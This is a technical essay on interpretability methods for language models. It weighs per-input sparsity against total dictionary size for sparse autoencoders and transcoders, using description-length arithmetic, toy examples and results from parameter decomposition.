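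- The graphs don't explain attention. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but not to the reason the model looked there, which is that "Aunt" came before it.
- Error terms can take over. In the graph for a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.
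- Inactive features can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when it recognises a name. Part of the reason it answers a question about Michael Jordan is that these features are off, and a graph of active features leaves them out.

The last problem bears most directly on per-input sparsity, because counting only the active features assumes that the inactive ones play no part in the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, someone would have to search nearly 30 million inactive features for the few that matter.

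### Too few active features can make the features wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that setting L0 too low can corrupt the features an SAE learns, so a shorter explanation isn't always better. They trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, so they could check the results. Their smallest test had five features, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on an average input. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away. One of the five features tended to occur together with the other four, and the SAE's directions for those four each came to include a small amount of it. When that feature instead tended to be absent if the others were present, their directions included a small negative amount of it. In a language model, the SAE's direction for "French poetry"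 might therefore include a small negative amount of "Harry Potter".

This happens because mixing features reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the SAE may use only one feature per input. If its feature for A points along A, the squared error is 0 on inputs that contain only A and 1 on inputs that contain both. If the feature points halfway between A and B, the squared error is 0.5 on inputs with only A and 0 on inputs with both. The halfway direction gives a lower average error when more than a third of the inputs with A also contain B.

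In a larger test, with 50 features of which 11 were active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features with the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and the wrong dictionary would look better on that plot. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed some features but got many right, whereas the SAE with an L0 of 5 got none right.

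Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an indirect test on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. A feature's direction should overlap little with the activations on most inputs, because most inputs don't contain its concept. This overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs with an L0 of about 200 also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may be too sparse.

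I would put less weight on the figure of 200 than on the general finding.

The tests didn't involve superposition, because the artificial features were all at right angles in a space with more dimensions than features. *SynthSAEBench* allows a harder test, since it packs its known features into only 768 dimensions and records the SAE's L0 next to the true one. The overlap measure also doesn't always rise when L0 is too high. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single correct L0.

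This finding is compatible with per-input sparsity, since it depends on the assumption that each input has a true number of active concepts and that this number is small. Even an L0 of 200 is only 0.6% of the 32,768 features in these SAEs. But the finding does mean that a lower L0 isn't better in itself. L0 should match the number of concepts active in the network, and researchers can shorten the explanation afterwards by dropping the features that matter least.

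Tests on GPT-2 by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, support this order. For a graph of a given final size, they got the best results by training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as they wanted to keep, then pruning the rest.

It's less clear whether current transcoders have enough active features. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds across all layers because the resulting graphs looked interpretable, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's figure of 200 is for a single layer. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since transcoders predict MLP outputs and their features serve several layers at once.

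### One prompt's graph is still large

At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 active features, and there can be millions of edges between them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses such graphs, traces only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

Pruning starts by scaling the edges into each node so that their absolute values add up to 1. If an output gets 0.6 of its input from feature A, and A gets 0.5 of its input from feature B, then B's influence on the output through A is 0.3. Adding up all such paths gives each node's total influence. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and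 explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Often hundreds of nodes remain, and tens of thousands of edges can still connect them.

They measure what a graph explains in two ways. Completeness is the average share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens and not from error terms, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt without passing through an error term. It is usually lower, because errors build up along a path. If 90% of the input is explained at each of four steps, only 66% is explained from end to end. For one prompt about an acronym, stricter pruning had this effect:

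| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in 27 nodes, but at that size more than 40% of the input to the nodes is unexplained.

Better transcoders can improve this trade-off. Zhuo and colleagues allowed 360 active features per token in Qwen3-8B, out of about 1.2 million, and kept the strongest regardless of layer. On average, most of the middle layers had 12 to 14 active features and the last had fewer than one. On 100 prompts, this gave a replacement score of 0.617, against 0.577 when every layer had exactly 10. A JumpReLU transcoder with 452 active features scored only 0.589, so the shorter explanations were also more complete. Some of that gap may come from tuning, because 41% of the JumpReLU features were dead. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues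 found that JumpReLU worked best for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 but needed more careful tuning. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but on different prompts and much smaller models.

Cross-layer features also shorten the chains a reader has to follow. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. In one example, a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features became a single step. But if the model builds up "Copenhagen" over several layers, the shorter graph describes a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

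Researchers can also choose a more informative target for the graph to explain. A standard graph explains one output token, so a long answer would need many graphs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds the same kind of graph for the score of a linear probe, which is a direction in the model's activations used to detect a concept. One graph can then explain why that concept is present.

The most effective way to make a graph readable is to merge its features into groups, as in the Dallas example. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's initial D matters there. Researchers form these groups by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams account for, because they leave out dull but necessary parts. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*,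 a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to form the groups automatically and measures the result. On two prompts about capital cities, the reduced graphs had an average completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, so nearly half of the influence on the answer came from outside the part a person would read.

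## Counting the size of the dictionary

An engineer can nearly always lower L0 by making the dictionary larger. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one feature per input and has only memorised the data, which hardly anyone defends. Judging how sparse an explanation is therefore has to take the size of the dictionary into account, and the dispute is about how much weight to give it.

Critics of SAEs also object that a summary should be smaller than what it summarises. A layer of GPT-2 produces 768 numbers per token, and Bloom's SAE replaces them with 25,000, of which 65 are non-zero on an average token. Defenders answer that the 65 non-zero numbers are the summary. Comparing the two positions requires a measure that accounts for both the number of non-zero values and the size of the dictionary, and Ayonrinde and colleagues propose using bits.

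### Explanations as messages

Suppose you want to send a friend a network's activations on a long text, accurate to within some agreed error. With an SAE, you can do this in two parts. You first send the dictionary, and then for each token you send which features are active and how strongly, which is enough for your friend to rebuild the activations. Computer scientists call this a two-part code, and it resembles sending a program's source code together with the compiler that makes it run. The length of the whole message is the description length:

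total bits = bits for the dictionary + number of tokens × bits per token.

Following Occam's razor, Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the SAE with the shortest total message among those that reach the same accuracy. They call it the MDL-SAE, after the principle of minimum description length.

To name one active feature in a dictionary of D entries, the sender needs log₂ D bits, because that many binary digits are enough to number all the entries. Sending its strength takes another B bits. For L0 active features, this gives

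bits per token ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D).

The right-hand side is an upper limit because a sender who knows how often each feature fires can give the common ones shorter numbers, as Morse code does with common letters.

In Bloom's SAE, naming one of 25,000 features takes 14.6 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow 7 bits for its strength, so each active feature takes 21.6 bits and the 65 active features take about 1,405. Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. The SAE's description is about a quarter as long, even though its dictionary has 33 times as many entries as the layer has neurons. The SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, so the comparison slightly favors it.

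### One feature for every input

Ayonrinde and colleagues also use the formula to rule out a dictionary with one entry for every possible text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so this dictionary would have 50,257¹²⁸ entries. Its L0 would be 1, because each text has its own entry. Naming an entry takes 128 × 15.6 ≈ 1,999 bits, so the formula gives 1 × (7 + 1,999) = 2,006 bits per token.

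The paper gives 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999, although its formula adds rather than multiplies. A reply to a reader's question online confirmed the multiplication and noted that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE's 1,405. The conclusion still holds, but the extreme dictionary takes 1.4 times as many bits as the SAE instead of ten times as many.

A bigger weakness of the calculation is that it counts every possible text, and nearly all of those are gibberish. Memorising the data only requires listing the activations that occurred. If the data contain a billion tokens, identifying one of a billion entries takes 30 bits, and the formula gives 37 bits per token. In bits per token alone, the SAE needs nearly 40 times as many as pure memorisation.

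Memorisation produces a longer message than the other explanations only if the message includes the dictionary. Each direction has 768 numbers, so it takes 5,376 bits at the same precision. The last column below spreads the dictionary's bits over a billion tokens.

| What the sender transmits | L0 | Entries in the dictionary | Bits per token | Bits per token with the dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
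| Raw activations | – | none | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| Bloom's SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| A dictionary 1,000 times longer, same L0 | 65 | 25 million | 2,052 | 2,187 |
| One feature per token in the data | 1 | 1 billion | 37 | 5,413 |

With the dictionary included, memorising the data is slightly worse than sending the raw activations, because the dictionary is a copy of them.

Sending Bloom's whole dictionary takes 25,000 × 768 × 7 bits, or about 134 million. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with raw activations, so the savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novella. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their calculations because its size is fixed while the number of bits needed for the tokens grows with the data, which makes the dictionary's share negligible in a large enough dataset.

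That reasoning holds for a dictionary that has stopped growing. The memorising dictionary adds a direction for every new token, so its size per token never falls. Whether the dictionary can be left out of the count therefore depends on how its size grows with the data, which L0 doesn't measure.

The number of bits per token does not depend strongly on dictionary size either. Each doubling of the dictionary adds one bit per active feature, or 65 bits per token for an L0 of 65. A thousandfold increase adds about 650. Doubling Bloom's dictionary would reduce the bits per token if it lowered L0 from 65 to 62, and so would making it a thousand times larger if that lowered L0 to 44. Someone who minimised bits per token would therefore accept very large dictionaries almost as readily as someone who minimised L0.

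Ayonrinde and colleagues did find a shortest message at a moderate size in their one experiment. They trained SAEs of different widths on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and compared those with the same reconstruction error:

- Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long messages because of the many strengths they had to transmit. Their features were small fragments of digits, and the densest ones resembled the output of principal component analysis, a standard method that describes data with a few dense directions.
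- Wide SAEs with a low L0 also had long messages, because it takes more bits to say which features are active. Their features looked like whole digits from the dataset.
- The shortest message came from an SAE in between, whose features were strokes that several digits could share.

The strokes are clearly the best explanation of the three, and it's encouraging that they also gave the shortest message. Still, this is one small dataset of simple images, and the calculation left out the dictionary. At the experiment's 5 bits per number, every 1,000 features of 784 numbers each would add about 65 bits per image when spread over MNIST's 60,000 training images. Including the dictionary might well have moved the optimum to a narrower SAE.

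### Does a reader recover the cost?

A computer can easily store the 25,000 directions in Bloom's dictionary, but a person who wants to use the explanation has to find out what the features mean. If that takes a minute per feature, Bloom's dictionary would take 417 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work. The 30 million features of the largest Haiku transcoder would take about 240 years at the same pace.

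This effort saves a person work later only if she meets the same features again. A feature in Bloom's dictionary fires on average once in 385 tokens, so someone who studies 2,000 tokens will meet it about five times. A feature in the Haiku transcoder fires on average once in 128,000 tokens, so over the same 2,000 tokens she would use most of the features she learned only once. Real firing frequencies are very uneven, so she would meet some features often, but the averages still show a large difference between the two dictionaries.

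Defenders of large dictionaries can reply that a reader doesn't have to learn the features in advance, because she can look up the labels of the active ones as she meets them. The labels hardly need to be longer, since telling 30 million features apart takes only about 10 more bits than telling 25,000 apart. But the labels still have to be written and checked, often by another language model, and the description length doesn't include this work, which grows with the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the activations and directions as the explanation, and they concede in a footnote that somebody would still have to put them into words.

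Looking up features one at a time also works only if each feature means the same thing whatever else is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this independent additivity: the explanation of several features together is the sum of their separate explanations. For example, "big", "blue" and "ball" add up to "big blue ball". If features changed one another's meaning, a reader might have to understand pairs of features, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has 312 million pairs. So the defence that only the active features matter depends on independent additivity holding across the whole dictionary.

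### Feature splitting

When engineers enlarge a dictionary, some of the new features represent concepts that the smaller one missed. Others divide a concept it already had, which researchers call feature splitting. A 2023 article in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, described this in dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 features. For example, a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Such a split can be informative, but the same research also found dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts, most of which few readers would need.

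Ayonrinde and colleagues use a toy model to show why low L0 encourages splitting. Suppose that concepts A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one feature for each concept and activate both features when both concepts occur. It can also have three features that never fire together, for "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B". Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well. The three-feature version always has a lower L0, because it activates one feature instead of two when both concepts occur.

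The number of bits may go either way. Saying whether something with probability p has occurred takes on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 0.469 for p = 0.1. The message needs this amount for each feature, with that feature's own probability.

| How often A and B occur together | Features | L0 | Bits per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (they are independent) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
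| 1% (they are independent) | 3 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% | 3 | 0.12 | 0.685 |

If the concepts are independent, splitting lowers L0 but lengthens the message. The extra bits are needed because the three features are encoded separately, so even when "A and B" is active, the sender uses bits to say that the other two aren't. If the concepts nearly always occur together, splitting improves both measures, and the combination arguably should have its own feature. Splitting starts to shorten the message at an overlap of about 2.5%. Message length therefore gives engineers a reason to split only some concepts, whereas splitting lowers L0 in every case. The bit counts in the table exclude the extra direction that splitting adds to the dictionary.

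Minimizing L0 and minimizing description length also give different features when one concept contains another. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. An SAE trained for low L0 will have separate features for "bird" and "animal other than a bird", with an L0 of 0.5, and each input takes 1.62 bits to describe on average. With features for "animal" and "bird" instead, the sender can first say whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This raises L0 to 0.75 but takes only 1.5 bits. It also matches how people think about birds. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore suggest SAEs whose features form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is.

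*A is for Absorption* shows a worse effect of the same pressure. The token "short" involves two concepts, "starts with S" and "short", and a readable explanation would activate one feature for each. An SAE can activate one fewer feature by building the "starts with S" direction into its "short" feature. The feature labelled "starts with S" then fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", without any visible reason. Someone reading the active features on that token would conclude that the model did not represent its first letter. The pressure for short explanations therefore makes the explanation of this token wrong, which is a problem even for a reader who cares only about that token.

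### Fifty attributes or a thousand animals

In an online debate about SAEs, researchers discussed an imaginary model that draws animals on request. The first half uses the request to set fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The second half draws the animal those variables describe. Suppose people ask the model for a thousand different animals.

A thousand features, one per animal, could explain the activations in the second half with an L0 of 1. An SAE would probably find features like these, and a longer dictionary might also contain "fat giraffe". The fifty variables could explain the same activations with an L0 of 50, since all of them matter for every drawing. The animal explanation is fifty times sparser by L0, but twenty times larger by global size.

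In this case, the smaller dictionary is the better explanation because the second half of the model has no separate procedure for giraffes. If a researcher set the fifty variables to describe a unicorn, the model would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. The attribute explanation predicts this, but the animal dictionary has no entry for unicorns. A reader who knew all thousand entries would still not know how the model draws animals.

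Describing a drawing by its animal can take fewer bits than describing it by its attributes. Naming one of a thousand animals and its strength takes 17 bits, while giving fifty attributes at 7 bits each takes 350. The attribute description becomes competitive only if the attributes vary freely. If each attribute has two possible values and every combination occurs equally often, both descriptions take 50 bits per drawing, because log₂ 2⁵⁰ is 50. The attribute dictionary still has fifty entries, but the animal dictionary needs 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. Two explanations can therefore use the same number of bits on every input and still differ enormously in total length once the dictionary is counted.

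One participant replied that language models aren't much like this model, which performs the same task on every input. A language model performs many tasks, but only about one at a time. A general list of variables would have to cover the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the politics of an author all at once. Most combinations would be nonsense, and the list would be longer than any SAE's dictionary. On this view, an SAE separates the tasks, and within a task it may still use a few dozen attributes that fire together.

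This is a good defence of SAEs, but it relies on the dictionary being limited in size. Minimizing L0 always favours one feature per animal. A limited dictionary counteracts this, because an SAE that has to cover every task may not have room for a thousand animal features. This constraint weakens if the engineer adds millions of entries.

The example gets harder if some parts of a model use the attributes and others use the animals. One part might store facts about elephants, while another works out that a furry animal will bother someone with allergies. With a dictionary of animals, the elephant facts are simple to describe, but the allergy rule needs up to a thousand small connections, one for each animal. With a dictionary of attributes, the allergy rule is simple, but each elephant fact needs fifty connections. Combining the two dictionaries doesn't help. Each set alone already sums to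 the activations, so both together would sum to twice the activations, and halving all the strengths would give features that match neither quantity the model uses. Some participants doubted that a model without a separate direction for "elephant" has the concept at all. Others concluded that researchers should decompose the network's weights to find the parts of the computation itself.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports something similar in real networks. Some concepts lie on curved surfaces in the activations, and each SAE feature captures only part of the surface. In GPT-2, for example, the features for the days of the week form a circle. A person could describe the circle in one sentence, but an SAE uses several features to represent it.

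A long dictionary may describe the text rather than the network. If texts mention many animals, an SAE might find animal features even in a network that doesn't use them. One test is to train an SAE on a network whose weights are random, so that any good features must come from the data. In an informal experiment on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, the SAE for the random network looked bad, and its best features responded only to single tokens. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested a wide range of Pythia sizes and several ways of randomising them. In many settings, the usual quality measures did not distinguish trained networks from random ones. A long list of features with good automated scores is therefore weak evidence that the network needs a long list.

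### Is there a right size?

Zhang and Wang's rule that the number of features should match the number of concepts assumes that the network has a definite number of concepts. If it does, that number is the right size for the dictionary, and it makes little sense to penalize an explanation for having that many features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) casts doubt on the assumption. It defines canonical units as a unique and complete set of indivisible parts, and it tests whether SAEs of any size find such a set.

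The paper tests completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice, so the new feature replaces the ones it resembles. The paper uses this method to move between SAEs for GPT-2, from 768 features up to 12,288. The larger SAEs contained both kinds of feature, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

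A dictionary with too few entries can also distort the entries it has. *Feature Hedging* (2025) gives a toy example in which one concept implies another and the SAE has a single feature for both. That feature mostly follows the first concept but mixes in a small part of the second. The smallest dictionary is therefore not necessarily the best, though in this case adding a second feature only replaces the mixing with absorption, the error in the "short" example.

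*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether features divide further by training a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 features in a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE has only 2,304 features and uses four on average to rebuild each direction. It split the Albert Einstein feature into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a small OpenAI model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the second one. But they reproduced only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein feature may not reduce to them.

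The paper explains this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six features, two of which are active on each image. A longer dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active per image. If each activation strength takes 7 bits, describing an image takes about 10 bits with the nine combined features and about 19 with the six simple ones, so the combined features look better here even when measured in bits per input. The difference in dictionary size grows quickly with the number of properties. For three properties with ten values each, the simple dictionary has 30 entries and the combined one has 1,000. For six such properties, the numbers are 60 and a million.

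The recommendation to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task is sensible, but it means that the length of a dictionary reflects the engineer's choice as well as the network's concepts. A dictionary of 30 million features therefore doesn't show that the network has 30 million concepts. Much longer dictionaries might still converge on a stable set of features, since the experiments covered only GPT-2 and a small Gemma model, with dictionaries of at most 98,304 features.

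The type of SAE also affects the features. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), each type builds in assumptions about the shape of concepts, so switching types can reveal new concepts or hide known ones. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that even repeated training runs find different features, and want researchers to report consistency between runs as a standard measure. The informal experiment on Pythia-70m found that the dictionaries from two runs were very similar, scoring over 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical directions, so the inconsistency may depend on the model or the training method.

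Even with a fixed dictionary, different explanations can have the same L0 and reconstruction error. Suppose the dictionary contains directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ = d₂ − 3d₁. The activations d₁ + d₂ can be explained by features 1 and 2, each at strength 1, or by feature 1 at strength 4 and feature 3 at strength 1, because 4d₁ + d₂ − 3d₁ = d₁ + d₂. Both explanations have an L0 of 2 and no error, but a reader would see different concepts. A short search of a public dictionary for Gemma 2 found an approximate case, in which one explanation contained only features for symbols and the other included a feature for expressing inability.

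That case is less striking than it sounds. The third direction was the second minus only a hundredth of the first, so the second and third features had nearly the same direction but different labels. The labels were probably wrong, or the dictionary had a duplicate. But a larger dictionary has more directions that might combine in this way, and more labels to get right.

Description length can break the tie. If feature 1 usually fires at strength 1 and rarely at 4, a sender will use a short code for strength 1 and a long one for strength 4, so the explanation with features 1 and 2 takes fewer bits. Choosing between two explanations of one token this way depends on how a feature behaves across the whole dataset.

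## Whether explanations of single inputs add up to an explanation of the network

Someone who accepts a dictionary of millions of features can still require that the explanations of single inputs fit together. If a researcher works out how a model closes one bracket, then how it closes another, then how it picks a pronoun, these explanations should gradually add up to an account of the model. On this middle position, the full explanation can be as large as the network requires, as long as the parts used on different inputs can be combined.

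Low L0 doesn't guarantee that explanations of single inputs add up to an explanation of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample in which they split a network's weights into components. For every training input x, they make up a set of weights θₓ that gives the same output on x as the real network, and declare that x needs only θₓ. They then add one more component, equal to the real weights minus the sum of all the θₓ, and declare that no input needs it. The components sum exactly to the network's weights, every training output is right, and each input needs only one component. But the components amount to a lookup table of the training data, and can be constructed without studying how the network computes its outputs.

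A network with two weights illustrates the problem. Suppose it multiplies its inputs by 2 and 3 and adds the results, and the training data are (1, 1) and (1, 2).

| Weights in use | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, 2) | Output on (2, 1), a new input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network: (2, 3) | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Component A: (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Component B: (0, 4) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| A and B together: (5, 4) | 9 | 13 | 14 |

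Component A explains the first input perfectly, and component B explains the second. Adding a remainder of (−3, −1) makes the sum correct. But neither component resembles the network or works on a new input, and the two together are wrong even on the inputs they were made for.

Counting the bits in the dictionary would also penalise a lookup table, as it did the dictionary that memorised activations. But the objection here would hold even if storage size didn't matter.

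### The condition for adding up

Let f(x | S) be the output on input x when the network's weights are the sum of the parts in the set S. If the parts in S₁ explain input x₁ and the parts in S₂ explain input x₂, Bushnaq and colleagues want the two sets together to work on both:

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂).

Components A and B fail because their union outputs 9 and 13 instead of 5 and 8. Splitting the same network into (2, 0) and (0, 3) passes. The first part alone is enough for the input (1, 0), the second alone is enough for (0, 1), and their union is correct on every input.

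A stronger requirement would guarantee the condition. On each input, every set of parts that includes the ones the network needs must give the same output. The union S₁ ∪ S₂ contains both S₁ and S₂, so it must work on both x₁ and x₂. The same reasoning applies to any number of inputs. A researcher could then merge her explanations of single inputs into an account of bracket closing, merge that with an account of pronouns, and in principle continue until she had covered the whole network.

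### How the method finds the parts

Bushnaq and colleagues built adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) around this stronger demand. Its first predecessor, introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), split toy networks into components that were each as large as the whole network, and kept only the few most influential components on each input. To reduce the computation, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used smaller components and tested them by removing them at random, again on toy networks.

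VPD trains four things together:

1. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts, W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each part has rank one, meaning that it reads the activations along a single direction v and writes along a single direction u. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Whatever the parts miss goes into a remainder, which training keeps small.
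2. A second network estimates the causal importance g of every part at every token. If g is 1, the network needs the part there. If g is 0, removing all or some of it should leave the output unchanged. The remainder always gets a 0.
3. The importance-minimality loss adds up |g|ᵖ over all parts, averaged over tokens, and so pushes importances towards zero. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to simply counting the parts that the network needs.
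4. Each part is multiplied by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays on, one with 0.4 can drop to 40% of its strength, and one with 0 can take any strength at all. Training then penalises any difference between the masked network's output and the original's.

There are infinitely many choices of r, so VPD samples some at random and finds others with an optimiser that searches for the masks that do the most damage. This search is the adversarial part of the name.

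Switching off all the unneeded parts at once and checking that the output stays the same can miss parts that matter. If two parts push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, so this simpler check would count both as unneeded, although removing either one alone changes the output. VPD has to count both as important. The lookup table fails for a similar reason. On the input (1, 1), component B is supposedly unneeded, so the optimiser can leave it switched on, and the output is then 9 instead of 5.

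This also prevents feature splitting. If VPD replaced one broad part with ten narrow ones and used only the right one each time, the other nine would sometimes stay on, and the output would be too large and point in the wrong direction. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving VPD between half and four times its usual number of available parts. The number it used stayed at 6,500 to 7,000 (by a different count from the one in the results below). Transcoders trained on the same network used nearly all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000 per dictionary. This is good evidence that the total reflects something in the network and not just the number of parts available, though it comes from one small language model, with similar results on an even smaller one and some toy networks.

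The weakness is the second network, which at the published sizes has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model. Masking tests its estimates, so nobody has to understand how it works. But finding which parts a new input needs takes either this large, opaque network or a long series of removal tests.

### Paying for simpler parts with a larger total

A rank-one part can still do two unrelated jobs. Suppose one part does job A on a quarter of all tokens and job B on another quarter. Splitting it gives two parts that each do one job and are each needed on a quarter of all tokens. The importance-minimality loss doesn't change, because half of the tokens still need one part each. So minimizing L0 gives no reason to prefer the split, and the split increases global size.

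VPD adds a frequency-minimality loss to encourage the split. If a part is important on s tokens in a batch, the extra penalty is proportional to

s × log₂(1 + s).

With 1,000 tokens, one part needed on 500 of them has a penalty of 500 × 8.97, or about 4,480. Two parts needed on 250 tokens each have a total penalty of 2 × 250 × 7.97, or about 3,990, which is lower even though the second part makes the dictionary longer.

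In an extreme toy construction, 64 circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide, and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits fall into eight groups, and the weights of all the circuits in a group add up to a single rank-one matrix. A decomposition could therefore use 8 parts or 64, with one active part per input in both cases. Using 8 parts is better by global size, but each part would cover eight circuits, so seeing one active wouldn't tell a reader which circuit was running. Bushnaq and colleagues saw hints of this problem in real decompositions, where some parts had two unrelated roles depending on whether the activations pointed along or against the part's reading direction.

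Bushnaq and colleagues justify the penalty in terms of bits. A small rounding error in a part does harm every time the network uses the part, so frequently used parts have to be written down more precisely. This works against the rule from the two-part code, where a frequent feature takes fewer bits because it can have a shorter name. They say they settled on the formula largely by trial and error, and they report that too small a weight on the penalty tends to leave fewer parts with several meanings each. The total therefore depends partly on how heavily the researchers weigh simplicity, even if it doesn't depend on how many parts they make available.

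### Grouping parts that work together

A mechanism may run through several weight matrices, whereas each rank-one part belongs to only one. VPD therefore has an optional last step that merges parts into groups. It looks for the grouping with the lowest total cost, where the cost is

the sum over all groups of s × (log₂ k + α × r).

Here k is the number of groups, s is the number of tokens on which a group is needed, r is the group's rank (the number of rank-one parts in it), and α is a constant that the researcher chooses.

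The two terms measure how much information two different readers need. The first studies the whole dataset and has a list of all the groups, so for each token she only needs to know which groups are active, which takes log₂ k bits per active group. The second sees a single token and has no list, so he needs the actual weights of the active groups, which take longer to describe the higher their rank. The constant α sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

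For two parts that the network needs equally often, merging pays if

α < c / (1 − c) × (log₂ k) / 2,

where c is the chance that the network needs the second part when it needs the first. With 10,000 groups, an α of 1 merges the two if they coincide more than 13% of the time, while an α of 60 requires 90%. A low α gives fewer, bulkier groups, which helps the first reader and burdens the second.

Bushnaq and colleagues penalize the length of the list because they assume that separate explanations should be easier to unify if the same groups recur on many inputs. The assumption is sensible, but they don't test it. They also didn't tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their own analyses because the single parts were usually interpretable enough. The method only groups parts that the network needs on the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose halves work on different tokens,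 as when attention looks up an earlier word.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on the small Goodfire model from the first section, where VPD used 9,972 of its 38,912 available parts. It used 3,709 parts in the first layer but only 848 in the second.

Some parts appear in nearly every explanation. In the second layer, one part of the attention weights is important on 96.7% of tokens and another on 99.8%. Together they make the model attend to the most recent tokens across several attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the first part, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply. A reader can learn this mechanism once and reuse it in almost every explanation, which is how explanations of single inputs are supposed to add up.

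The next table shows how well the parts reproduce the model on new text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The last column gives the share of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
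| Needed parts, plus the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the parts with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

This is encouraging for the aggregation condition. As we combine the explanations of more inputs, we move from the bottom row, with only the needed parts, towards the second row, with all of them. The loss is better in the second row than in the bottom row, and the random mixtures lie in between. So adding parts from other inputs probably does little harm on average.

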